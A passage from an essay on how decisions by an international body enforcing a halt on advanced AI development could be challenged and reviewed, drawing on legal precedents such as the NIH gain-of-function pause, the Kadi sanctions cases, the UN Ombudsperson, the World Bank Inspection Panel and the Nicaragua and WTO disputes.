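Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had exempted ten of them. Five of the ten concerned flu and five MERS. The head of the agency that funded a project could exempt it if the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". There was no independent panel, and the policy gave scientists who were refused an exemption no one else to appeal to.

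Nearly half of the projects still got through. The MERS projects show why exceptions were needed. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a drug on mice may adapt the virus until it makes them ill. Taken literally, the rule counted this as making a virus more harmful to mammals. The NIH also wanted this research, since it had funded it. Applicants to a halting actor could not count on being judged by a body that wanted their work to continue. The virologists could also look for private money or work abroad, but a researcher under a worldwide halt would have no such alternatives.

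The argument about the rule itself took much longer. The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had advised on the bird flu papers a few years earlier, and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits that ran to more than a thousand pages. The National Academies held two public meetings where scientists could argue that the pause was too broad or that most of the paused experiments should never resume. In May 2016 the board recommended extra scrutiny before funding for a small class of the riskiest projects. The government adopted a review procedure along these lines in December 2017 and lifted the pause.

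Exceptions may have made the pause more tolerable and the rule harder to change. Scientists whose grants were restored had less reason to keep pressing for changes to a badly worded definition. An actor that has halted AI development might use exceptions this way on purpose, exempting well-connected laboratories so that nobody influential still cared about the rule that bound the rest. Professional societies should therefore be able to challenge a rule without waiting for a refused applicant to come forward.

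Researchers should also be able to challenge a rule before anyone has broken it or been refused permission. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the US Supreme Court let drug companies sue over a Food and Drug Administration order that they print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label or advertisement. The government said the companies should wait until it enforced the order against one of them. The court disagreed because waiting would force them to reprint everything at great expense or risk serious penalties. Researchers under a halt would face a harsher version of this choice, since the MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised runs above its limits are aimed at superintelligence. The draft would let them ask for a clarification, but that would not let them overturn the rule.

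All of these routes serve people who want to do research. After the pause ended, a panel within the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals and approved new bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose earlier papers had caused the 2011 dispute. The public learned of this in February 2019 from a reporter at *Science*. The department had not announced the decisions, published the reviews or named the reviewers. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, objected in a newspaper article, but they had no formal way to challenge an approval.

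### Complaints from the public

Complainants who have no project of their own are more common in environmental law. The Aarhus Convention, which European governments signed in 1998, gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Its members include the European Union, most European countries and several Central Asian ones. A committee of nine independent experts checks whether they comply, and any person or organisation can complain to it for free. Complainants don't have to be citizens of the country they complain about or show that it harmed them.

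The committee began accepting complaints in October 2003 and had received roughly two hundred from the public twenty years later. Governments could also complain about one another, but they did so only a handful of times. In 2004, Romania and Ecopravo-Lviv, a group of Ukrainian environmental lawyers, both complained about a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta, which Romania shares. The committee considered the cases together and found that Ukraine had not let the public take part properly. Ecopravo-Lviv would still have brought the case if Romania had decided that good relations mattered more.

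Ten complaints a year is a small number, although people might complain more often if winning brought them more. The committee's findings do not bind governments, which may also be why governments agreed to let members of the public complain. The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and considers whether the complainant could have gone to a national court first. A country that joins can opt out of public complaints for up to four years.

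The courts of the European Union apply a narrower test. Since 1963 they have let people challenge a measure addressed to somebody else only if it singles them out in some way. In 2018 families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji, along with a Sami youth association from Sweden, sued the EU for setting weak climate targets. The judges ruled that they could not bring the case because climate change affects everyone in one way or another, and the highest court agreed in 2021. The same test would block every challenge to an approval that put the whole world at risk, although such approvals most need to be open to challenge.

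ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained to the Aarhus committee about this test in 2008, and the committee eventually found that the EU was breaking the convention. The EU widened its rules in 2021. Environmental organisations can now ask an EU institution to reconsider a much larger range of its decisions, and since 2023 other members of the public can too. Those acting in the public interest need the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more member countries, with at least 250 from each. The institution that made the decision reconsiders it, and the organisations can then take its reply to court.

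A halt could use something similar. Patients' organisations could challenge refusals that delayed a treatment, and safety campaigners could challenge permits they thought reckless. Requiring signatures from several continents would make it harder for one government or company to manufacture a campaign. But a signature threshold that suits rich countries with good internet access would exclude many people elsewhere, and people in police states could hardly sign at all. Established organisations should therefore be able to complain without signatures, even if they work from abroad.

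### Flooding, delay and sabotage

Defenders of a halt have good reasons to want narrow rules on who may bring a challenge. Some challengers would aim to overwhelm the review body with filings, and others would want the halt to fail. Even without them, the review body could receive more cases than it can handle.

This last problem nearly overwhelmed the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts complaints from individuals in dozens of countries. In 2011 it had about 160,000 cases waiting. Of the cases it decided, it rejected the great majority without examining their merits. A reform that took effect in 2010 let a single judge dismiss hopeless complaints, which had previously required a committee of three. Staff also grouped complaints that arose from the same fault in a country's laws. By the end of 2018 the backlog had fallen to about 56,000, and individuals could still bring complaints.

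The harm from a flood of challenges depends on what the challengers want. A company that hopes to break the halt gains little by filing a thousand appeals against refusals, as long as the ban stays in force while reviewers work through them. The appeals would mainly hurt honest applicants waiting in the same queue. A group that opposes all AI research could do more damage by challenging every permit, if each challenge automatically froze the project. Challengers to a permit should therefore have to show a specific danger before a project stops. Appeals against refusals can wait their turn, because the delay endangers no one.

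Some challengers would appeal mainly to learn the actor's reasons. Suppose a laboratory that means to cheat submits forty slightly different optimisers and appeals against each refusal. If the actor has to disclose the gist of its reasons every time, the laboratory can work out which changes worry the inspectors most. Reviewers could treat near-identical applications as one case and give a single summary for all of them. They could also disclose less to an applicant who keeps submitting the same idea, although it would be hard to tell a cheat from an honest but stubborn scientist.

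Another concern is that companies with a great deal to lose would bring the most cases. Thomas tests Pettit's theory mainly against international economic law. Many treaties in that field let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration, while a local company with the same grievance has to use the ordinary courts. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company. Few governments could ignore a threat on that scale. If chip makers had similar rights against members of a halting coalition, small countries might drop sensible rules to avoid a lawsuit.

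Arbitrators have sometimes refused to hear claims from companies that restructured to gain standing. When Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, the tobacco company Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and sued under the treaty. In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim, calling it an abuse of rights, because the company had restructured to gain standing when it could already foresee the dispute. A body that reviews a halt's decisions could adopt the same rule. It could also let companies seek permits and fair treatment but not lost profits, which would remove much of the incentive to use litigation as a threat.

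Other filters would be harder on poorer challengers. Filing fees deter nuisance cases, but a fee too small to matter to a chip maker might stop a university. Requiring people to try their national courts first keeps small disputes local, but some countries lack effective courts, and the Aarhus committee sensibly allows for this. Security checks would be worse. If the actor could reject challengers as suspected sympathisers of the people it was policing, it could silence most of its serious critics, because the researchers who know enough to contest a technical ruling are often the ones who wanted to do the banned work.

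A challenger's motives matter less than they seem to. Someone who wants the halt to end may still be right that an inspector misread a file. If reviewers can change a single decision, they can correct that mistake and leave the rest of the halt in place.

### The actor's own staff

Employees would often know about mistakes before anybody else. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers who report violations, but many disagreements involve no violation or secret. For example, an analyst who believes her colleagues have set a threshold too high needs somebody outside her chain of command to consider whether she is right.

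Any employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, can challenge its decisions by filing a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues studies it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, the agency's former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his view and then his appeal. He may well have been wrong, but everyone who ruled on his argument worked for the agency whose decision he was challenging. Most people heard about the dispute only when the Associated Press obtained his report.

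A halting actor could let its staff bring challenges to the outside review body. It would have some reason to hesitate, because an official who had lost an argument at work could prolong it for years, and colleagues might stop speaking frankly in meetings if they expected their remarks to appear in a complaint. Requiring staff to use an internal procedure first, with a short deadline for an answer, would settle most disputes. The reviewers could hear the rest in private.

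Letting staff bring challenges would also help outsiders who cannot see the evidence. The American inspector in the Nairobi case had no objection to the optimiser, has no stake in the project, and has read the whole file, including whatever the team is not allowed to see. If she had standing, she could ask for a review that the university cannot argue for properly without that evidence. Her government might prefer her not to, especially if it had accepted the Chinese refusal in return for a favour elsewhere, so she would need the right to complain without its permission and some job protection.

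## Review bodies, their powers and the cost of delay

If the American inspector asked for a review of the Nairobi refusal, somebody would have to read the file and decide who was right. A halting actor could have its own staff reconsider the case, appoint an ombudsperson, set up a panel to establish the facts, or accept the jurisdiction of a standing court.

| Reviewer | Who usually appoints it | What it may examine | What it can do |
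|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | The actor, from its own staff | Everything, including secret files | Replace the decision |
| Ombudsperson | The institution under review or its parent body | Complaints, and whatever files officials agree to share | Usually only recommend |
| Fact-finding panel | The institution's governing board | Whether officials kept to their own rules | Publish or report its findings |
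| Standing court | Member governments together | Whether a decision was lawful, and sometimes whether the facts support it | Cancel or suspend the decision, and sometimes award compensation |

Internal reconsideration is quick, and it avoids most of the problems with secret evidence because the reviewers already have clearance. It works well for simple mistakes such as a misread file, but colleagues tend to miss the same things. In Britain, people who are refused a disability benefit must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to an independent tribunal. In the early 2020s, tribunals ruled for the claimant in roughly seven out of ten hearings about the main disability benefit, although officials had already looked at each claim twice. The department's overall error rate was much lower, because people with weak cases often give up before a hearing, but the tribunals still corrected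 many decisions that officials had upheld.

A standing court has judges with fixed terms, so the actor can't choose a friendly panel for each dispute, but someone still has to appoint them. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Every government had to agree to each new member, and from 2017 the United States, which thought the body had exceeded its powers, blocked all appointments. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear a new appeal. A halting coalition could avoid this by having the remaining judges fill any seat that governments left empty for more than a few months.

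### How the Security Council came to accept review

The UN Security Council can make security decisions that bind every state, and for years nobody outside it could review them. In 1999 it ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and it later extended the order to people it linked to al-Qaeda. A committee of the Council's fifteen members keeps the list and decides by consensus. Once it adds a name, banks everywhere must freeze that person's money and border officials must turn them away. In the early years the committee gave listed people no reasons, and a person could get off the list only if a government took up their case.

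In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman who denied any link to terrorism. The European Union copied the listing into its own law within days, and he sued. The EU's lower court dismissed the case in 2005. It reasoned that reviewing the EU's copy would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision, which it could do only for breaches of a few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture.

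The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that it must review every EU law, including one that carried out a UN decision, though it claimed no authority over the UN itself. It accepted that warning Kadi beforehand would have let him move his money, but the EU had not told him the reasons afterwards either, so he couldn't answer them and no court could check them. The court annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that he couldn't empty his accounts while the EU corrected its procedure. In that time the EU sent him a summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply, and listed him again in November.

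This left European governments with a UN duty to enforce a list that their own courts might stop them from enforcing. In 2009 a Canadian judge, in another man's case, compared people on the list to the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of. That December the Council created an Office of the Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010. She could collect information and set out the arguments on each request, but any one of the Council's fifteen members could still keep a name on the list.

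In September 2010 the EU's lower court annulled Kadi's second listing and remarked that the Ombudsperson was no substitute for a court, partly because removing a name still required the sanctions committee's consensus. In June 2011 the Council reversed the default in Resolution 1989. Since then, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A member who objects can also ask the full Council to vote within that time, but keeping the name then takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. In the first ten years of the rule, nobody used either route to overturn a recommendation.

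The committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case. In July 2013 the European Court of Justice upheld the 2010 ruling. It held that the authorities must give at least one specific reason for a listing and supply evidence for it. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough, but the EU had produced no evidence for them.

Kadi's two earlier court victories had not released his money, because the EU listed him again after the first and its appeal kept the second from taking effect. He got his money back through the Ombudsperson, an office that would probably not have existed without pressure from the courts. The Security Council had reason to give in to that pressure because it depended on European banks and governments to enforce its sanctions. A halting actor that relied on other countries' customs officers and judges might face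 similar pressure, but one that enforced the halt with its own missiles would not.

Under the MIRI draft, either superpower can block an exemption for the Nairobi team. If the 2011 rule applied, a reviewer's recommendation would take effect unless both governments rejected it, so China could block the exemption only by persuading the United States that the optimiser was dangerous. Both governments would probably refuse this rule for large training runs, but they might accept it for runs in the middle band.

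### How well the Ombudsperson works

By the end of March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions and the committee had decided 105 of them, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee granted 72, which took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list, and refused 33. A notice from the UN Security Council (2025) records one more removal through the office that June.

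More than two-thirds of petitioners have therefore won, a high rate for a body that cannot give orders. The rate has fallen, though. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) had recorded 65 successes in 88 decisions by December 2021, so only 7 of the next 17 petitions succeeded. People with strong cases may have applied early, and 17 decisions are too few to prove that the office has become stricter.

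In a recent case, the office sent the petition to the committee in December 2023 and spent six months collecting information from governments. It then discussed the case with the petitioner and others, and submitted its report in October 2024. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, presented the report to the committee on December 23, and the petitioner came off the list sixty days later, on February 21. Recent refusals came on the day of the presentation or soon after it was due. The whole process usually takes twelve to fourteen months.

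*Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024) explains that Malanjum asked whether there was enough information to justify keeping a person on the list now, not whether the committee had been right to list them. This let him consider the petitioner's account, which the committee had never heard, and he did not have to accept the findings of national courts. But the process gives a successful petitioner neither compensation nor a ruling that the committee made a mistake. If reviews of a halt worked this way, the Nairobi team might receive its permit after a year without learning whether the inspector had been wrong or had changed his mind.

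The office also depends on governments for evidence. It has 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified information, but in the two cases it finished between April and September 2024, seven states did not reply. Since 2024 petitioners have received the full report with security-sensitive passages removed, whether they win or lose. The reports are still not public, so outsiders can't compare cases.

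The Ombudsperson's office is not fully independent. The Secretary-General fills the post in consultation with the committee whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews. As Ombudsperson, Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the UN's budget, and he complained that the office still lacked full autonomy. When the UN ran short of money, he had to postpone an interview with a petitioner until the funds arrived. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would leave in October, hoping to avoid a gap before his successor started. The post had been empty for nearly a year in 2017 and 2018.

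Disputes among Council members can slow the process too. The committee that considers the Ombudsperson's reports had no chair in March 2025. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the longest period without chairs for the Council's committees since records began in 1979, and reports that this has put significant strain on their work. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the dispute, which was mainly about who should lead the committee on Iran, continued in August. A dispute like this could easily delay a petition unrelated to Iran.

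The Ombudsperson covers only the UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Most sanctioned people and organisations are on other lists, according to *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026), so they have no access to the office. In 2024 the Security Council improved the procedure for those lists, but it did not give anyone the power to make a recommendation that takes effect by default.

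Powerful people can sometimes get off the list without the Ombudsperson. In 2025 the Council itself removed Syria's new president and interior minister, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*. In February 2026 the committee removed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that had led the overthrow of the previous Syrian government. There may have been good diplomatic reasons for these removals, but an ordinary petitioner has no comparable diplomatic benefit to offer the Council.

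Lang, in *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, thinks the "temporary golden age" of international courts is probably over. He expects states that want some oversight to choose more flexible bodies like the Ombudsperson, even though it falls short of what a court requires. An actor that has halted AI development would probably do the same. The Ombudsperson's record suggests that such a body could still be worth having if its recommendations took effect by default, and if the reviewer had a secure salary and budget and could review every type of decision.

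### A panel that investigates but does not bind

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as dams and roads. In the 1980s it supported the Sardar Sarovar dam in India, which would displace well over a hundred thousand people. After years of protest the bank commissioned an independent review, which found in 1992 that the bank had neglected its own policies on resettlement. The following year the bank's board created the Inspection Panel, so that people harmed by a project could complain without going through their government.

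The board appoints the panel's three members for a single five-year term each. Nobody who has recently worked for the bank may join, and members may never work for the bank afterwards, so they have no reason to please it in the hope of a job. Two or more people who live in the project's area can complain that the bank has broken its own rules and that this has harmed them or is likely to. The bank's managers respond, and the panel checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate. If the board agrees to an investigation, the panel visits the site, interviews people and reads the bank's files. It then reports to the board, and the managers propose how to respond to the findings.

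The panel cannot stop a project or order compensation. It examines the bank's conduct, not the borrowing government's, and does not judge whether the bank's policies are good. The board refused or restricted several investigations in the 1990s but has generally approved them since. The panel's findings have no effect unless the board acts on them, unlike the Ombudsperson's recommendation, which takes effect if the committee does nothing.

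Some of the findings have had large effects anyway. In 1999 the panel investigated a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers in western China onto land that Tibetan and Mongolian herders used. It found serious breaches of the bank's rules on the environment and indigenous peoples. In July 2000 the bank's directors would not approve the plan without further work. China then withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the project itself. The complaint kept the bank's money out of the project but did not protect the herders from their own government.

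A panel like the World Bank's might suit complaints about inspectors who copy data or disregard their own procedures. It has more access than a journalist, and its members can question staff without having to decide whether an experiment is dangerous. It would be much less useful to a team that thinks the rule itself is wrong. The panel would be weakest if the halting actor could decide which complaints it investigated, as the World Bank's board can.

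### How closely a reviewer should look

Even a court with the power to cancel decisions may choose to check them only lightly. Lawyers call the degree of scrutiny the standard of review. In the Nairobi case, a court applying the lightest standard would ask whether two inspectors had considered the application and looked at the right code. Under a somewhat stricter standard, it would ask whether any reasonable inspector could have refused the application.

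An even stricter standard would examine the reasoning and the evidence. In 1983 the US Supreme Court applied this standard to a government agency that had withdrawn a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency argued that manufacturers would choose automatic seat belts that drivers could unfasten. The judges sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, a flaw they could see without engineering expertise. A reviewer could similarly ask whether the inspector had considered letting the Nairobi team use its optimiser on a smaller run.

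Under the strictest standard of review, the reviewer decides the question afresh, running her own tests on the optimiser and replacing the inspector's view with her own. The 2013 Kadi judgment set a less strict standard, requiring the court to check for itself that the facts behind at least one of the reasons given for the decision were true.

A few weeks before the airbags decision, the same court was much more deferential about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no significant radiation. Environmental groups challenged the assumption, but the court upheld it and said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Predictions about which training runs are dangerous would be a clear example of such predictions.

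The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a general account of when people should defer to an authority, which Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, applies to international law. On this account, an authority is legitimate over you if following its instructions helps you act on the reasons you already have better than your own judgment would, and if getting the right answer matters more than deciding for yourself. You should then sometimes obey even when you think the authority is mistaken, much as a passenger should usually follow the crew's instructions in an emergency.

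If inspectors are better than judges at spotting dangerous optimisers, Raz's test favours deferring to the inspectors, and catastrophic stakes strengthen the case for doing so. Suppose inspectors refuse a thousand projects, ten of which are dangerous, and all thousand applicants appeal. A reviewer who decides afresh and is right 95 per cent of the time would release about 940 of the 990 harmless projects. She would also release a dangerous one about once in every two thousand appeals, which is far too often if one such project could kill everyone.

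This risk would be smaller if the reviewer could cancel a refusal but not grant the permit. Another pair of inspectors would then decide the case. If they missed one dangerous project in a hundred and wrongly refused 19 per cent of the harmless ones, as in the earlier example, about 760 harmless projects would eventually go ahead, and a dangerous one would get through once in 200,000 appeals. The real risk would be higher, because the second pair would share some of the first pair's blind spots. But this arrangement would keep most of the benefit of strict review at a small fraction of the risk.

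The argument for deference also applies only to questions that the inspectors know more about than the reviewer does. They have no special expertise on whether a Kenyan hospital was treated like an American one, or whether the file described the right chips. Nor are they experts on how much danger people should accept for a cure, which people may want to decide for themselves even if somebody else would decide it better. A reviewer could apply a stricter standard to these questions.

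Lefkowitz adds that people need a way to tell whether an authority judges better than they would. For a halt, the review body could test the inspectors by sending them a few applications whose correct answers it already knew, without telling them which ones. If the inspectors refused nearly every harmless test application, the review body would have good reason to look harder at their other refusals. These tests would be a weaker measure of the inspectors' ability to recognise a new kind of danger, since nobody would know how to write a test for it.

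### Waiting for a ruling

A right to review may do little good if the ruling comes too late. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the al-Qaeda list, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Once the Swiss began enforcing the travel ban against him, he could hardly leave the enclave. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005, but he stayed on the list until 2009.

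Courts often deal with delay by granting interim relief, which suspends a decision until they have ruled on it. The judge has to compare the harm of suspending a decision that turns out to be right with the harm of enforcing one that turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the Nairobi team asks for permission to train its model while it appeals against the refusal. Let *p* be the probability that the run is dangerous, and *H* the harm it would then do. If it is harmless, blocking it wastes *d* for each of the *t* months that the appeal takes. The expected harm from allowing the run is *pH*. The expected harm from blocking it is (1 − *p*)*dt*, because the delay is a loss only if the run was safe. The two are equal when

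*p* = *dt* / (*H* + *dt*).

Suppose each month of delay costs $100,000, and call this one unit, so *d* = 1. The appeal takes three months, so *t* = 3. Let *H* be a million units, or $100 billion, about the damage a very severe hurricane does. The break-even probability is then 3 in 1,000,003, or about 3 in a million. If the run is more likely than that to be dangerous, the judge should keep it switched off.

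This estimate is generous, because people who want a halt fear disasters much larger than a hurricane. If the run might kill eight billion people, and each life is valued at only $1 million, the break-even probability falls to about 4 in 100 billion.

Nobody could show that a new training method was safe enough for interim relief, because when experts calculate a tiny risk, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than the risk itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a team's experts put the danger at one in a billion, but one in ten thousand such calculations contains a serious error, and in those cases the real danger is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about 10 in a million, which is already too high.

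Projects that the actor has plausible grounds to call dangerous would therefore almost never get relief, and a careful judge would be right to refuse it. That makes the speed of the review much more important. In the example, a wrongly refused team loses $50,000 if the appeal takes two weeks, $300,000 if it takes three months, and $1.3 million if it takes thirteen months, as a petition to the UN Ombudsperson might. To work faster, a review body could hire its own technical staff in advance and set itself a deadline for each stage. If it missed a deadline, the project should stay on hold, but the actor could start paying the applicant for the delay.

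### When relief is cheap

Many of a halting actor's decisions carry much less risk. Suppose it freezes the accounts of a chip dealer in Singapore whom it suspects of smuggling, and the dealer asks for enough money to pay his staff for three months. If he is innocent, missing the payroll does him one unit of harm a month. If he is guilty, he might spend the money on more smuggling and do ten units of harm. The break-even probability of guilt is 3/13, or about 23 per cent. If the bank pays the staff directly and this cuts the harm from ten units to two, the break-even probability rises to 60 per cent, so a judge could release the money even if she thought he was slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent.

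The Security Council accepted something similar in December 2002, when it let states release frozen money for food, rent, medicine and legal fees. Other modest relief would be easy to design for a halt. A judge could order inspectors to store seized chips instead of destroying them, or let a university keep paying its researchers while their experiment is on hold.

Some orders restrict almost nothing that the other side had a right to do. In January 2020, two months after The Gambia began its genocide case against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya and to preserve evidence. Myanmar was already bound not to commit genocide, so the court could restate that duty without waiting years for the final judgment.

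Interim relief could matter most to a country facing an attack on a data centre, because people killed in the strike can't be compensated if the intelligence turns out to be wrong. If the country switched the chips off and let inspectors guard them while a court heard the case, waiting would add little danger, and the balance would favour suspending the strike. If it kept the chips running and only asked for more time, the balance would favour the attacker.

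### Who supplies the numbers

The calculation has a weakness if the halting actor supplies *p* and *H* itself, because the actor can always claim a harm large enough to outweigh the cost of delay. If it set *H* at the death of everyone, it could defeat nearly every request, including some that had little to do with AI.

Judges sometimes accept such claims largely on trust. In 2008 the US Supreme Court considered limits that lower courts had put on the Navy's sonar training off California because the noise could injure whales. Senior Navy officers swore that the training was essential for finding enemy submarines and that the limits would impair it. The court lifted the disputed limits and gave great weight to the officers' professional judgment. It had few other people to consult, and a court reviewing a halt might have even fewer.

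Opponents of AI research could use the same trick when they challenge a permit. In August 2008, critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order to stop it from starting. They feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. With *H* that large, the formula would have required keeping the machine off for almost any *p* above zero. The court refused the order, and the collider started in September.

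The physicists had evidence that did not depend on trusting them. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, calculated that these natural collisions had already matched its whole experimental programme about 100,000 times over. A review body could look for comparable evidence about an AI project. If laboratories had used an optimiser for years before the halt without trouble, that would count against a high estimate of its danger, though it would not show what the optimiser could do on a much larger run.

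The review body could also require the actor to fix its estimates before it knows who will appeal. The actor could publish a table giving a range for *p* and *H* for each type and size of project. If it then claimed that a crop-disease model could do more harm than the table allowed, it would have to explain how, at least to a reviewer with clearance. An applicant should also be able to question the actor's estimate of the harm from blocking a project, since blocking a new vaccine could kill a great many people. This makes the comparison fairer but sometimes less useful, because if both sides can claim millions of deaths, the result depends mostly on whose guess the judge believes.

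Making the actor pay compensation for its mistakes would give it some reason to be honest. In England, a private company that asks a court to stop a competitor's project until trial must normally promise to compensate the competitor if it loses. Courts usually excuse public authorities from this promise when they are enforcing the law, because the fear of a large bill might make them too cautious. The same worry applies strongly to a halt, because an inspector should not hesitate over money when a training run might be lethal. Compensation could therefore come from a common fund instead of the inspectors' own budget, and the review body could publish how often each office's mistakes led to payments.

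## Getting the actor to obey a ruling

Suppose the review body finds the Nairobi team's optimiser harmless and cancels the refusal, but the halting actor keeps the chips switched off. The actor might have nobody to fear, so it isn't obvious why it would obey.

The French lawyer Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that nobody could make a supreme power obey a ruling. He reasoned that a state's laws are commands, that somebody has to issue them, and that whoever does so can't be subject to the laws or to any other power in the state. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, agrees that a state needs a final authority but denies that this has to be one of its parts. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who tours all the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university. The university is the colleges operating under common rules. In the same way, the final authority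 in a state can be the whole system of voters, legislature and courts, whose parts check one another.

A state that halted AI development could hold supreme power at home and still lose a case, if its officials obeyed the judges. That would help people at home much more than it would help a university in Nairobi.

### Exit, argument and alliances

Pettit's *Legitimate International Institutions* deals with the same problem between states. Pettit points out that a formal right to leave does not protect a member that would suffer too much by using it, although international bodies often stress that their members joined voluntarily and may leave. A small country that sells most of its crops abroad can leave the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the countries that buy those crops can then raise their tariffs. Leaving a halt would achieve even less, because the ban would still apply and the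 country would have given up its seat.

He has more hope for public argument. A strong state that wants others to cooperate has to defend its conduct in terms they could accept, which rules out "because we can". Once it gives a reason, others can hold it to that reason. If the halting actor says it rejects new optimisers only because they are dangerous, it will struggle to explain why an American company got permission to use one.

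Weak states can also act together. At a WTO meeting in Cancún in 2003, Brazil, India, China, South Africa and other developing countries refused a farm-trade deal along the lines the United States and the European Union had agreed on. The meeting ended without a deal.

The rich countries at Cancún wanted signatures that other countries could withhold. Pettit accepts that arguments and alliances restrain the strong only where power is roughly balanced, and an actor that has halted AI development looks like the clearest case of imbalance. If that actor wants nothing from Kenya or its allies, they have nothing to withhold, and it can tolerate embarrassment.

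An actor with a monopoly on advanced AI can still need other people for almost everything else. Pettit describes an extreme case of domination in which the powerful party can interfere without penalty, difficulty or opposition, but most power falls short of that. In the first year of a halt, the actor might still need to import food and machinery and get permission to enter foreign data centres. Fifty countries acting together could then press it to obey a ruling by withholding those goods and that permission.

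The balance would probably get worse with time. An actor that kept its own AI could use it to replace imports, design weapons and automate inspections, while everyone else made no such progress. Pettit's condition might hold when the treaty was signed and fail fifteen years later, even if the text stayed the same.

### When a powerful country loses

Powerful countries have escaped review even while they still needed their allies. In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had Nicaraguan harbours mined. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, and stopped taking part. It later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

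In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed compensation. The House of Representatives had voted two days earlier to give the Contras another $100 million.

The UN Charter lets a country that wins at the court ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did, and in July and again in October eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance. Both times, three members abstained and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then backed the judgment by 94 votes to 3 but could not enforce it. Nicaragua, which had claimed at least $370 million, never received compensation, and in 1991 a new government friendlier to Washington dropped the case.

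American senators arguably had more effect than the judges. In April 1984, a month before the court issued an interim order against the mining, they voted 84 to 12 for a resolution against funding it, and the administration soon said the mining had ended.

The Security Council couldn't enforce the judgment because the loser had a veto there. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft has the same flaw. Barring members from voting on their own cases would fix this in theory. A better rule might avoid a vote altogether, for example by automatically cutting the actor's budget for each month that it ignores a ruling.

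Under WTO rules, the losing country can't veto a ruling alone, because members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. A losing country can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Indonesia did this in 2022 after a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on nickel exports. The United States did it in 2023 after panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018. It said that the WTO had no authority to review decisions about national security.

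Some of the American complaints had merit. The Appellate Body often missed its ninety-day deadline, and American officials of both parties thought it invented obligations that governments had never agreed to. Most other members still wanted it back. By mid-2025, a group of 130 members had proposed more than eighty times to fill the seats, and the United States had refused every time.

In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Its arbitrators issued their first ruling in 2022, in a dispute about Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. Their rulings bind only the members that joined, and the United States is not one of them. Kenya and Brazil could set up a similar court to hear challenges to a halt, but the halting actor could ignore its rulings unless it joined too.

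### Sanctions on the judges

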